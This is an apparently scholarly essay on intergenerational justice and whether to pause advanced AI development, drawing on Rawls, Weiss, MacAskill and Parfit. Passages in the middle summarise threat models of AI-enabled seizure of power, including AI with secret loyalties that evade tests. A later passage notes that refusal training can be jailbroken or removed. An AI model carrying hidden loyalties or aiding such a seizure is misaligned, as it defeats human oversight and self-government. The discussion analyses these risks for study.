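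However, later generations cannot repay an earlier one for what it saves. In a growing economy the first generation is the poorest, and saving makes it poorer still. In *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, Solow (1973) concluded that under strict maximin, the first generation of a growing population should invest just enough to give each later worker as much capital as its own workers have.

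Suppose a poor first generation can either live at level 4 and leave its successors at level 4, or live at level 3 and let every later generation live at level 10. Maximin requires the first option. A society that starts poor therefore stays poor, even though a modest sacrifice would have made all its descendants rich.

Rawls recognized that the difference principle would require too little saving, so he used a separate just savings principle between generations. People behind the veil of ignorance do not know which generation they belong to. They weigh what they could reasonably ask of their parents against what they would be willing to do for their children, and they must choose a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Rawls's principle does not require a generation to make its successors richer once just institutions are secure.

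This principle can require the transition generation to make some sacrifices for its successors, but it gives no reason to rush towards superintelligence to make future people as rich as possible. It also rules out lock-in under unjust rulers, because later people would inherit institutions they could not make just. It offers less guidance on extinction, because if there were no later generations, nobody would inherit too little.

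### Two generations and four outcomes

The figures in the next table are invented. They show how well life would go for living people from now on and for the generation after them. Zero means that people get nothing of value.

| Path and outcome | Living people | Next generation | Worst-off generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Fast and successful | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Fast, with early extinction | 0 | No one | 0 |
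| Fast, with extinction after the living have died | 8 | No one | 8 |

If early extinction is a realistic possibility, the worst outcome of going fast is 0. Delay guarantees 5, so it is the better option under maximin. If people could rule out early extinction, the worst outcome of going fast would be 8, and going fast would be the better option under maximin even if late extinction were certain.

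Late extinction scores 8 because the next generation, which would have had 10 after a delay, never exists and so is not counted. This makes late extinction as good as lasting success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weak person-affecting view on which only people who exist at some time count, and combining that view with maximin gives this result.

Harsanyi's view has the same problem as maximin. He thought that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the society with the highest average welfare. If the two generations are the same size, the average is 7.5 under delay and 8 under late extinction, where only the living are counted.

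Maximin's preference for delay also takes no notice of how likely early extinction is. Let *x* be its probability, and suppose that the alternative is success. A decision-maker who wants the highest expected welfare for living people will go fast if

(1 − *x*) × 8 > 5, which means *x* < 37.5%.

There are positions between this and maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One is pessimism in the absence of sharp probabilities. The other is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when people know the odds. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's version of risk avoidance, a cautious person might, for example, square the probability of doing better than the worst case. She would then go fast only if

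(1 − *x*)² × 8 > 5, which means *x* < 21%.

*Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) examines Buchak's extension of her theory from one person's choices to the distribution of welfare in a society. Her approach avoids Harsanyi's objection because a small enough risk no longer determines the choice. But none of these calculations includes the next generation, so none gives a reason to avoid late extinction.

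### Repairing the gap

A simple fix is to count a missing generation as a loss. If that generation scores 0, late extinction falls from 8 to 0 and delay ranks above it. But the result depends on the score chosen, and with a 6, late extinction would still rank above delay.

It is also hard to say who suffers the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that nobody has a right to exist, and that preventing a person's existence does not harm her. A defender could say that the loss belongs to a whole generation, so that a couple who decide against children do nothing wrong. But humanity will presumably die out eventually, whatever happens with AI. If every empty place counts as 0, every path has a worst score of 0, and maximin can't choose between them. The defender would have to set a date after which empty places stop counting and justify that date.

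A sufficiency threshold requires that everyone have enough, rather than that the lowest position be raised as far as possible. John Stuart Mill applied a similar standard to parents, who he thought should not have a child unless it would have "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". Delay gives living people 5, so it meets a threshold of 4 but not one of 6. Early extinction meets neither. The level of the threshold therefore determines whether living people can object to waiting.

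Experiments suggest that many people find a threshold natural. In work cited by Sunstein, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) asked people to choose a principle for distributing goods. Most rejected both maximizing the average and the difference principle, and preferred to maximize the average with a floor that nobody may fall below. With a floor of 4, this principle would reject fast development as long as early extinction was a realistic possibility. The threshold makes maximin less extreme, but the principle would still rank late extinction above delay, because nobody falls below the floor and the average is higher.

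The veil of ignorance looks more promising, since someone who might belong to any generation has a reason to care about all of them. However, Rawls's parties know that they exist, so they can ignore the empty place in the last row of the table and count on getting 8. To make them fear the empty place, the veil would also have to hide whether they will ever be born. Even then, some possible people are never born on any path, so strict maximin would again score all paths equally. If the parties considered their chances instead, they would want as large a population as possible to improve their odds of being born. Decker reached a similar conclusion about consulting everyone who could ever exist. Rawls himself refused to include merely possible people in the original position.

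Rawls's test for saving gives stronger support for protecting the worst-off generation. It asks what rule a person would want earlier generations to have followed. She would be unlikely to accept a rule that let them live more comfortably by causing a disaster after their deaths, because she might be alive when it happened.

### From the table to AI

The last row of the table describes an unusual catastrophe, in which humanity ends without anyone being killed. This might happen if people preferred the company of machines and stopped having children. In most late catastrophes, people would be alive to suffer, and the row would be something like 8 for the living and 1 for the next generation. Even without any repair, maximin then ranks delay higher. The same is true of a lock-in that gave the living 8 and their successors 3.

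If advanced AI might realistically kill the people now alive, leave their children to die in a later disaster or trap them under bad rulers, protecting the worst-off generation means delaying AI development. Strict maximin clearly favours speed only if the one remaining danger is a painless end to humanity. Someone who disagrees in that case has to count people who never exist or appeal to a duty to continue humanity that does not depend on how well or badly off anyone is.

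The case for delay depends more heavily on the assumption that delay guarantees the living a score of 5. If a later launch could also kill everyone, delay may score 0 too, and the choice depends on which path makes catastrophe less likely. Maximin also sets no limit on how long to wait. A permanent ban that left the living with a score of 1 would still rank above any option with a realistic chance of 0, despite the harm to the old and the sick. A sufficiency threshold would allow people to wait for a safer launch only while the living still have enough.

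## The case for leaving later generations their options

Suppose an AI regime that nobody could remove made every later generation richer than any before it. Under maximin, those people would have no grounds to object, yet they could never change how they were governed. Anyone who wants to object on their behalf needs a principle that covers what later people can decide as well as how well they live.

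In 1989, Edith Brown Weiss proposed a principle for natural and cultural resources that she called conservation of options. In the wording that the National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) credits to her, each generation must conserve the diversity of these resources so that it does not "unduly restrict the options available to future generations". In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, Weiss (2008) argues for this principle on the grounds that the living cannot predict what later people will value, so they must leave them the means to pursue their own values. She adds two companion principles: each generation should leave the planet no worse than it found it, and everyone should have fair access to what earlier generations left.

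The United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* uses the example of a trust fund to show how options differ from quality. A trustee holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If she swaps them for worse companies of the same kinds, the fund loses quality but stays just as diverse. If she puts everything into one oil company, the fund may keep its value but loses its diversity.

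For institutions and technology, "options" could mean how many choices people have, how good those choices are, or whether people can undo what they inherited. Counting choices is misleading, because a citizen in 2200 might have ten thousand careers to choose from and no way to replace her government. Judging the quality of her choices requires some idea of what she will value, which Weiss says nobody can know. Defining options as the ability to undo what was inherited avoids both problems and fits AI best, but people must be able to use that ability in practice. A legal right to switch off an AI system is of little use if hospitals and the power grid would fail an hour later.

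### Path dependence and lock-in

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, and by then changing sides meant moving road signs and replacing buses all over the country. That was ordinary path dependence, because the change was expensive but affordable. In a strict lock-in, later people could not make the change at any price they could afford.

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) denies that there is a sharp line between the two. In the essay "Persistent Path-Dependence", he objects that defining lock-in as an inescapable state leaves out cases where rulers could change course but never will. The best definition he knows, from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is that a feature of society is locked in once most of the uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out has gone.

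That definition works for forecasting, but for a theory of what generations owe each other, it also matters who could still make the change. If only a dictator can abolish his office, his subjects have lost that option even though he still has it.

Permanence is not wrong in itself. Permanently eliminating malaria, for example, would not deprive later generations of anything they would want. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists lock-in separately from other lasting changes, such as the elimination of all disease.

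### How advanced AI could close options

Rulers have always depended on troops to obey orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd, and on workers and officials for revenue. If AI systems and robots did the fighting, policing and producing, people could no longer stop a dictator by refusing to cooperate. MacAskill thinks that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once nobody needs human labour for the economy or the army. He draws on work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar about how a small group might seize power. The group might use AI systems that are loyal to one leader instead of an institution, or that have secret loyalties tests do not detect, or it might have exclusive access to AI that can plan a coup.

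So far, no dictator has been able to rule beyond a natural lifespan. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind, live indefinitely and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

A regime would not need such technology at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. If a regime has a 10% chance of falling in every decade, it has a 35% chance of lasting a century and a 0.5% chance of lasting five centuries. If the chance starts at 10% but the regime halves it every decade, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling.

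Advanced AI could also make rules outlast the people who wrote them. MacAskill describes how a dominant power might train an AI system to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that system in charge of the military and police AIs or have them defer to it in disputes. The power stores copies of the system in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As the enforcers learn and change, it reloads the original system to check that they still have their original goals. MacAskill compares reloading the system to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means.

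The scheme depends on developers giving an AI system a goal and ensuring that it keeps that goal, which they cannot yet do reliably. If they learn how, AI will be less likely to escape human control, but this kind of lock-in will become easier.

The population might not resist a dictator. Most new beings might be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents or governments might be able to choose children's preferences too. MacAskill expects that a dictator would then have little need for surveillance, since his subjects would be designed to support him. People born into such an order could not choose another one, whether or not it harmed them.

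One group might also gain lasting power by claiming resources in space early. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, so a country or company that used a brief lead in AI to capture much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Beyond the solar system, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that settlers could defend a star system more easily than others could attack it, because attackers would have to cross light years in view of the defenders. Under a rule of "finders keepers", whoever was strongest when settlement began might then own nearly everything for good. He is not confident of this, and the argument assumes that industry would grow explosively after advanced AI. It is therefore weaker than the argument about rule on Earth, which assumes only that machines can replace soldiers and workers.

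People could also lose options without anyone planning it. A hospital that uses AI to read its scans may stop training radiologists, and after twenty years it may employ nobody who could do the work. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, treat such entrenchment as a source of path dependence, though their main concern is environmental damage. Clarke and Whittlestone connect the problem to the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive.

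Dependence on AI begins as ordinary path dependence, which can be reversed. For example, a hospital that relies on AI to read its scans can hire radiologists again. The dependence would become lock-in if AI systems ran the food supply, the power grid and the courts all at once, and no government could withdraw them without letting many of its citizens die.

### What waiting can buy

Economists' method for valuing options goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974). *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* models the decision whether to develop a piece of land when the development is irreversible and its future costs are uncertain. The same reasoning applies to launching advanced AI, and the figures used here to illustrate it are invented.

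Suppose that launching now yields 100 with a probability of 0.8 and −200 with a probability of 0.2. Its expected value is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

Someone who had to choose between now and never would launch, because never launching yields 0. But suppose people can also wait, which costs 10 and reveals which case holds. In the good case they launch and get 100. In the bad case they do not launch and get 0. The expected value of waiting is

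0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 = 70.

Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than launching now, and all of this advantage comes from learning. If people waited and learned nothing, they would still launch and end up with 40 − 10 = 30. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. He also shows that the result does not depend on risk aversion, so a person who doesn't mind gambling has the same reason to wait.

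Waiting can be better than launching now even if the tests are imperfect. If they never rejected a good system but caught only half of the bad ones, waiting would be worth 50. If they caught only a quarter, waiting would be worth 40, the same as launching now.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original model assumes information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Biologists can study a forest that nobody has cut down. But some dangers of AI may become visible only in a finished system, in which case people would learn much less under a ban on building it. It would then make more sense to build the system and delay its release, as Bostrom recommends, provided researchers can contain it while they study it.

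Making a launch reversible can also take the place of delaying it. If people could withdraw a bad system after losing 50 instead of 200, launching now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, as much as waiting.

The method doesn't determine how good or bad the outcomes are. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of keeping options open mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. People who disagree about AI may likewise disagree mostly about the values assigned to the outcomes, such as the 100 and the −200.

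The total also doesn't show how the gains and losses are divided between generations. Suppose the living would receive 60 of the 100 gained from success and bear 50 of the 200 lost from failure, while later people would receive and bear the rest. Suppose also that the living would bear the whole loss from waiting.

| | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | 38 | 38 |
| Later people | 2 | 32 |
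| Total | 40 | 70 |

The living gain 10 in safety from waiting and lose 10 from the delay, so the whole net gain of 30 goes to later people. If the living lost 20 from the delay, waiting would still have the higher total, 60 to 40, but they would get only 28 instead of 38. Some of them would lose far more than others, because the loss includes the lives of people who die before the launch.

Later generations could compensate people alive today for part of what they lose during a pause in AI development. The United Nations University text suggests that governments can use bonds to spread the cost of repairing environmental damage over several generations. A government could similarly borrow to improve medical care during a pause and leave the debt to those who benefit from the pause, but this could not compensate people who die before it ends.

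### When the sum favours launching

If the chance of the bad case were only 2%, launching now would be worth 94 and waiting would be worth 88. Someone who compared only these totals would launch, but a duty to conserve options might still require people to wait.

One reason is Weiss's idea that each generation holds the planet in trust. A trustee may not gamble the fund's capital mainly for her own benefit, even at good odds. Page's *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* draws a related contrast about energy, between discounting long-term costs before adding them to present ones and treating them as a matter of justice between generations.

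Another reason to leave later generations their options is that the figures reflect the values of people now alive. The 100 for success is their estimate of how much a certain kind of world is worth, and the people who have to live in that world may think it worth much less.

Ouyang, in *Particularist Relational Egalitarianism and Intergenerational Justice*, imagines a generation that builds an AI system that will make its successors prosperous. The system also secretly steers them, through education and the media, into living by its developer's idea of a good life. Under a theory concerned only with how much people have, this may not be unjust, because the successors have at least as much as earlier generations. Ouyang argues that building the system would wrong them, because they have as much right as anyone to decide how to live. Prosperity would not make up for this, just as paying a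 person does not excuse manipulating her.

Every generation shapes its successors through schools and laws, but children can find out what their teachers wanted them to believe and reject it. Ouyang's AI hides what it does and gains influence over time, and its makers know this in advance. The case therefore strongly supports a duty not to build permanent control on purpose, but gives weaker support to a duty to avoid a 2% chance of creating it by accident.

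MacAskill wants to keep options open because humanity has almost no idea what the best future would look like and needs time to find out. If a superintelligence could prove that it knew the answer, this reason would no longer apply, but Ouyang's still would, because people could object that nobody had let them choose.

### Keeping decisions reversible

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. He thinks this matters most for questions nobody is yet wise enough to decide, such as the rights of AI systems and the use of space. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued, in a letter to James Madison, that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations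 on permanent agreements started five years later, and the new agreements took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

MacAskill concedes that governments might spend huge sums competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal. He also notes that Jefferson's argument, that the earth belongs to the living generation, would fail if that generation never died. A further weakness is that expiry dates affect only arrangements that need renewal, such as treaties. A superintelligence will keep running after its licence expires unless someone can still switch it off.

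Slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly improve their own successors, could postpone several kinds of lock-in at once. Governments could limit how many chips or power stations are built each year, and require that people continue to make the important decisions in AI research. Each country would fear that the others would cheat, but MacAskill is somewhat hopeful about cooperation, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten anyone now in power. He also expects that rivals would soon detect cheating and could respond, which makes cooperation easier than if they dealt with each other only once. However, he admits that governments would find it hard to police improvements in software. As the option-value example shows, a slowdown is worth its drawbacks only while people learn from it.

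People who are dying lose less from safeguards against AI-enabled autocracy, because most of these safeguards require little delay. Developers can train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and can restrict how their own executives use them. Governments can buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. However, a leader who controls the legislature can still change the law that the systems obey. MacAskill also suggests speeding up AI development in democracies to keep autocracies from dominating, but this could leave less time for safety. He acknowledges that some of these measures could encourage an arms race.

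Restrictions on claims in space seem to require even less sacrifice. A treaty could make ownership of anything beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, and nobody would lose much today, because nobody can get there.

The most ambitious proposal is to build limits into the AI systems themselves. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states. One answer is a "foreclosure guarantee", a step that would make such an attack difficult or impossible for the United States to carry out. Its AI systems might be unable to design decisive weapons, or might refuse every request to design them.

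Building AI systems that refuse to contribute to new weapons faces serious technical obstacles. Users have often got AI systems to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo that training. Rivals would need to confirm that every system they knew of had these limits and that no secret system existed, which might require intrusive tracking of American data centres. Since much ordinary science also has military uses, such a system might have to refuse to help with a lot of useful research.

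AI systems also help to build their successors, so the guarantee would last only if each system refused to help create a successor that lacked it. The guarantee would work by preventing changes to AI systems' goals, but researchers usually regard the ability to make such changes as a safeguard against accidents. However good the principle, the technology would be much the same as for the AI-enforced constitution. Patell and Guest warn that technology for permanently fixing a principle such as state sovereignty could also fix poorly chosen or malicious ones.

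They also point out that a guarantee might not need to last forever. Rivals that expect to catch up would need protection only until they did. A ten-year guarantee would do less damage than a permanent one if its principle turned out to be mistaken, but it would be less reassuring to a country that expected to be defenceless in the eleventh year.

### Options that waiting closes

Delay also closes options, most completely for people who die waiting. A woman of eighty who dies during a pause never gets the chance to choose a longer life. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem with the climate. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they cannot recover, but they may allow irreversible warming.

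Critics of Weiss's principle have similarly objected that the best way to conserve options is to change nothing, which leaves the poor in poverty. The United Nations University text replies that new technology can conserve options by providing substitutes for what people use up. Solar panels, for example, take land that could have grown crops, but they save scarce fuel. The principle is therefore compatible with building AI, and treatments for ageing would widen the options of everyone who received them. Weiss also says that a fair principle must not require the present generation to make unreasonable sacrifices for uncertain future needs.

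None of this shows how to weigh a dying person's options against those of people not yet conceived, and the word "unreasonably" leaves the question open. The principle most clearly supports waiting while people are learning something that could change the decision. If they stop learning, those who are still dying have a strong case for ending the wait.

A long pause could also create the kind of power it was meant to prevent. As methods improve, developers will need fewer chips to train the same system, so inspectors who began with a few large data centres would have to watch more and more of the world's computers. MacAskill mentions tracking AI researchers as well as computing power to verify an agreement. He warns that a slowdown led by one country or one project could leave one extremely powerful entity, and he prefers a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a leading country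 in which several companies share power. An agency that controlled all advanced computing could use each term of its mandate to make renewal more certain, which is how escape velocity begins. Someone who cares about later people's options therefore has a reason to oppose a very long pause, even apart from the harm to people who are dying. A short pause on the largest training runs would require much less control.

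### Closures worth keeping

Some options should be closed to later generations. A country that abolishes slavery denies its descendants an option their ancestors had, and the descendants have no claim to get it back. MacAskill makes the more general point that failing to lock in one's values can seem reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later.

Weiss forbade only undue restrictions on later generations' options, and abolishing slavery hardly counts as one. It takes away slaveholders' power over other people and lets those who would have been enslaved control their own lives. A ban on permanent dictatorship likewise closes one option to protect many others.

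But people who lock in their values can be wrong about which options to close off. In another of his examples, Ouyang imagines a great Greek scientist of about 300 BC who bought two slaves and saw nothing wrong with it, because tradition and philosophers such as Aristotle supported slavery. If his city could have built an AI system to enforce its values forever, the system would probably have enforced slavery. People today may hold views that their descendants will find just as bad, and they can't know which.

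Abolition in the United States succeeded without being made irreversible. Congress and the states could repeal the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, by the same slow procedure they used to adopt it. AI rules that later generations could change only slowly and by large majorities would leave similar room to correct mistakes. But these rules would not protect anyone from a majority that was large and patient enough, and its victims might wish their ancestors had left it fewer options.

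## Whether future people can complain about what AI does to their world

People born under an AI regime that nobody can remove might wish their ancestors had waited before building it. It is harder to say that their ancestors wronged them, because almost none of these people would exist if their ancestors had waited.

Suppose that in 2028 a company releases an AI system that can do most bookkeeping. Inês, a 29-year-old bookkeeper in Lisbon, loses her job, retrains as a nurse in Porto, meets Daniel there and has a daughter with him, Rosa. If a two-year pause had delayed the release, Inês would have kept her job until 2030, and by then she would have been living with a colleague in Lisbon and expecting his child. Even if she had still met Daniel, they would have conceived at a different time, from a different egg and sperm, so their child would not have been Rosa.

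Rosa later takes a job, a flat and a husband that other people would have had without her, so those people have different children. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), the British philosopher Derek Parfit notes that such effects, unlike ripples in a pool, do not fade. Parfit gave the non-identity problem its name and submitted this unfinished paper the day before he died.

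A rough calculation shows how quickly the pause would change who is born. Suppose that half the people born in the first generation after the decision would have existed with or without the pause, which is a generous estimate. Suppose also that people choose partners without regard to whether they belong to this group, and that when both parents belong to it, half of their children do too. Then the share of people who would exist under both policies is 0.5 × 0.5² = 12.5% in the second generation, under 1% in the third and about one in 33,000 in the fourth.

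Philosophers disagree about how soon two policies would lead to entirely different populations. Filippo Magni thinks this could plausibly happen only in the very remote future. Gosseries (2023) suspects in *On Partial Non-identity Cases, Teaching Frugality and Philosophy's Performativity* that the problem starts earlier, and suggests that actuaries could help settle the question. On the figures above, about a century would be enough.

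Suppose that Rosa's grandson Luís lives in 2120 under a regime of AI police and officials. He is healthy and comfortable, but he has no say in how he is governed and never will. He blames the developers who refused to pause, since a pause would have given people time to prevent this. The developers could reply that he would never have been born if they had paused. On the ordinary understanding of harm, an action harms someone only if it makes him worse off than he was before or than he would otherwise have been. Luís did not exist before the launch and would never have existed after a pause, so on this understanding the developers did not harm him.

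### Who is left to complain

The developers' reply has a different force in different AI disasters.

| What happens to later people | AI scenarios | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|
| They never exist | A failed launch kills everyone; people who live for centuries stop having children | Anyone the launch kills, but not the people who are never born |
| They have lives worth living, with something badly wrong | A rich dictatorship with AI police; an AI that enforces its makers' values forever; a disaster in 2150 that kills people who had lived well until then | People who owe their existence to the launch |
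| They have lives not worth living | Rulers use life-extending medicine to keep prisoners alive in pain; a regime breeds people for forced labour and misery | People who would have lost nothing by never existing |

A late disaster belongs with lock-in in this table, even if it ends in extinction, because its victims are real people who would not have existed without the launch. Parfit's closest example is a cheap energy policy whose effects on the climate kill many people centuries later. The policy is not worse for any of them, because under a cleaner policy different people would have been born instead.

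A future person's complaint is hardest to dispute when their life is not worth living. Parfit imagines Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Parfit says that Sam's life would be bad for him in itself, as a toothache is bad without being compared with anything. This avoids the odd claim that never existing would have been better for Sam, when there would have been no Sam to be better off. Deliberately creating such a life would harm Sam as much as making an existing person's life equally wretched would harm that person. A developer therefore cannot dismiss the complaint of a prisoner in permanent agony by saying that he owes his existence to the launch of an AI system.

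Few philosophers would deny Sam's complaint. The dispute is mostly about people like Luís and about people who never exist.

### Falling below a threshold

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lukas Meyer defends a definition of harm that does not require comparing the victim's life with one she could not have had. An action can harm a person by causing her to live below a level of well-being that everyone ought to reach, even if she would not have existed without it. If the agent could not avoid causing harm of this kind, the action counts as harming her only if he failed to minimize it.

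Whether this definition helps Luís depends on where the level is set. Meyer suggests setting it at basic needs, such as food, that every human body has regardless of nationality or religion. Luís has these needs met, so a comfortable lock-in would not harm him, though a lock-in that kept people hungry would harm them. If the level is instead a just set of institutions, which is how Meyer interprets Rawls's savings principle, Luís falls below it however rich he is. The definition therefore easily covers cruel forms of lock-in, but it covers prosperous ones only if its defenders count self-government among the things everyone ought to have. It could also cover a disaster in 2150 that killed people in their twenties.

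An account based on rights and thresholds does not cover the case where no later people exist. Meyer concedes that such an account may give no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to one with nobody in it.

### Wronging people without making them worse off

Even if Luís falls below the threshold, he may be glad to be alive. Some philosophers infer that he would waive whatever right the developers violated, and that the developers therefore did not wrong him. But people can be glad of how things turned out and still have a complaint. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline still wronged him.

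Hurley and Weinberg (2015) make a related point about consent, arguing that a person's later endorsement of an act shows only whether he is better off existing despite the wrong, not that nobody wronged him. They think this is a problem for theories that derive all moral reasons from good outcomes, whereas a theory of what people owe each other can explain the wrong. Luís could say that he has a right to take part in governing himself, that the developers built a system to take that right away, and that his pleasure in being alive does not excuse them.

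Parfit objects to answers of this kind with an example of two women. Any child Sarah has will have a disease that kills at forty, though life until then will be good. Clare will have a child with the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait. But if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So if Sarah violates no right, neither does Clare, and something else must make Clare's choice wrong. Parfit thinks it is wrong because she could instead have had a different child who would have lived twice as long.

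A two-year pause would be roughly as demanding for developers as a two-month wait is for Clare. We can test whether the objection works against Luís with a case in which humanity could survive some other danger only by submitting to permanent AI rule. Founding the regime might then be permissible, as Sarah's choice is, although its subjects would live just as Luís does. Parfit could conclude that the choice in Luís's case was wrong because there was a better alternative, not because it violated Luís's rights.

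A defender of rights can make the good reply that rulers do something to their subjects every day, whereas nobody does anything to Sarah's child by letting it have a disease that no one could prevent. The founders in the emergency might have a sufficient excuse for infringing a right, but the developers who refused to wait two years would not. The rights answer therefore still works for lock-in. It is harder to apply to ordinary bad luck that AI makes more common, such as a poorer natural environment. It does not apply to extinction, because people who never exist have no rights to violate.

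### Whoever comes to stand there

The Canadian philosopher Rahul Kumar explains how developers can wrong Luís without knowing that he in particular will exist. According to *Navigating Nonidentity*, Kumar holds that a moral principle must be justifiable from the standpoint of each type of person it affects, and that a future person is wronged by treatment that someone of her type could reject. One such type is a person who must live under a government she can never change. Developers can consider what someone in that position could reasonably reject, and, as with the lead paint in the nursery, what they owe her does not depend on who she turns out to be.

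Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, extends the idea to risk. Kumar thinks that a reckless driver who endangers a parent and child wrongs them both, even if the car happens to miss them. Similarly, people living in 2200 could say that a developer wronged them by running a 5% risk of permanent dictatorship, even if they live in freedom.

Kumar's example concerns risks that people impose to get small benefits for themselves, so it fits a race for market share better than it fits a launch that might save dying people. People who weigh complaints by probability would also still give a very small risk little weight. Within those limits, his view covers lock-in and late disasters better than the threshold does, because it applies even if Luís is not poor or miserable.

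It is less helpful on extinction. If everyone dies, nobody occupies the later standpoints. If the gamble succeeds, people in 2200 will exist, but the danger they escaped was partly the danger of never being born, which would have been no loss to them. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon, whose work Meyer discusses, offers them a better complaint: creating a means of extinction undermines human security, which people need to live lives of value, whether or not extinction ever happens. On her account, people could complain if they had to live under threat from an AI that might kill them at any time, but not if the danger had ended before they were born.

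### Duties without victims

The Belgian philosopher Axel Gosseries thinks philosophers have given harm too large a role in justice. His *What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (2024) sets out three ways around the non-identity problem: changing the concept of harm, relying on the overlap between generations, or explaining duties to the future without appealing to harm. He prefers the last because he thinks a distribution can be unjust even if nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

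Suppose justice requires each generation to leave the next a fair share of political power. The developers who created the regime left Luís's generation none. To show that this was unjust, one only has to compare what his generation received with what it should have received, without asking what would have happened to Luís if there had been no launch. This objection applies to lock-in even when the people living under it are rich. It does not apply directly to extinction, because a generation that never exists cannot receive an unfair share.

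Gheaus and Meijers (2025), in *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?*, reply that this answer has a serious theoretical drawback, though they allow that it may be worth accepting. Part of the appeal of talking about justice is that someone can say "you did this to me". If an injustice needs no victim, it becomes harder to explain why a couple who decide against children do nothing unjust. Gosseries can answer that the duties he describes concern what later people should receive if they exist, but this also confirms that his view offers no argument against a painless extinction.

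### Parfit's wider principle

Of the main answers, only Parfit's applies directly to people who never exist. He starts from the No-Difference View, which holds that a bad effect matters equally whether it falls on people who would have existed anyway or on people whose existence depends on the choice. He illustrates it with two medical programmes. One would treat babies in the womb for a rare condition. The other would find women who carry the condition and advise them to delay conception until treatment had removed it. If both would prevent the same number of children from being born with the resulting handicap, he sees no reason to prefer one to the other, even though only the first would help children who had already been conceived.

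If Parfit is right, people deciding about a pause could ask how well people will live without worrying about who will exist. In the 2017 paper, he tries to explain why by arguing that causing someone to have a good life gives that person an "existential benefit", even though not existing would not have been worse for her. One outcome is then in one way worse than another if the people in it benefit less than the people in the other would have. On this view, the launch may have been good for Luís but was still wrong, because the people who would have lived instead of him after a pause would have benefited much more.

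The same principle implies that extinction is bad even when it is painless. Parfit imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. Nobody is worse off, but Parfit thinks this outcome would probably be very much worse than a long human future, and that choosing it would be wrong. The example is uncomfortably close to what supporters of faster AI development hope medicine will achieve, although living longer doesn't require giving up children.

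The philosopher David Boonin accepts that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. He admits that this is hard to believe of a policy that makes people slightly richer now and kills tens of thousands of people 500 years later. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some other act would be worse for nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw. This reply works well for safeguards that burden people today very little, such as an expiry date on an AI system's authority. A pause in AI development does not meet its conditions, because it would be worse for a 78-year-old man who dies before it ends.

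Many philosophers prefer a compromise that Parfit calls the Two-Tier View. They give some weight to Luís's bad situation, but less than if it were worse for him. Parfit argues that this view leads in a circle. Consider three outcomes, with the age to which each person lives:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
| C | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

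Suppose outcome B is better than outcome A for Tom, outcome C is better than B for Harry, and A is better than C for Dick, and each person exists in both of the outcomes compared. Anyone who gives extra weight to people who exist either way will then rank B above A, C above B and A above C. Parfit thinks the three outcomes are equally good. Such a cycle of rankings could arise in AI policy, where governments can choose among launching now, pausing briefly and pausing for decades, each of which leads to a partly different population. A government that compared these policies two at a time could always find a reason to switch to another.

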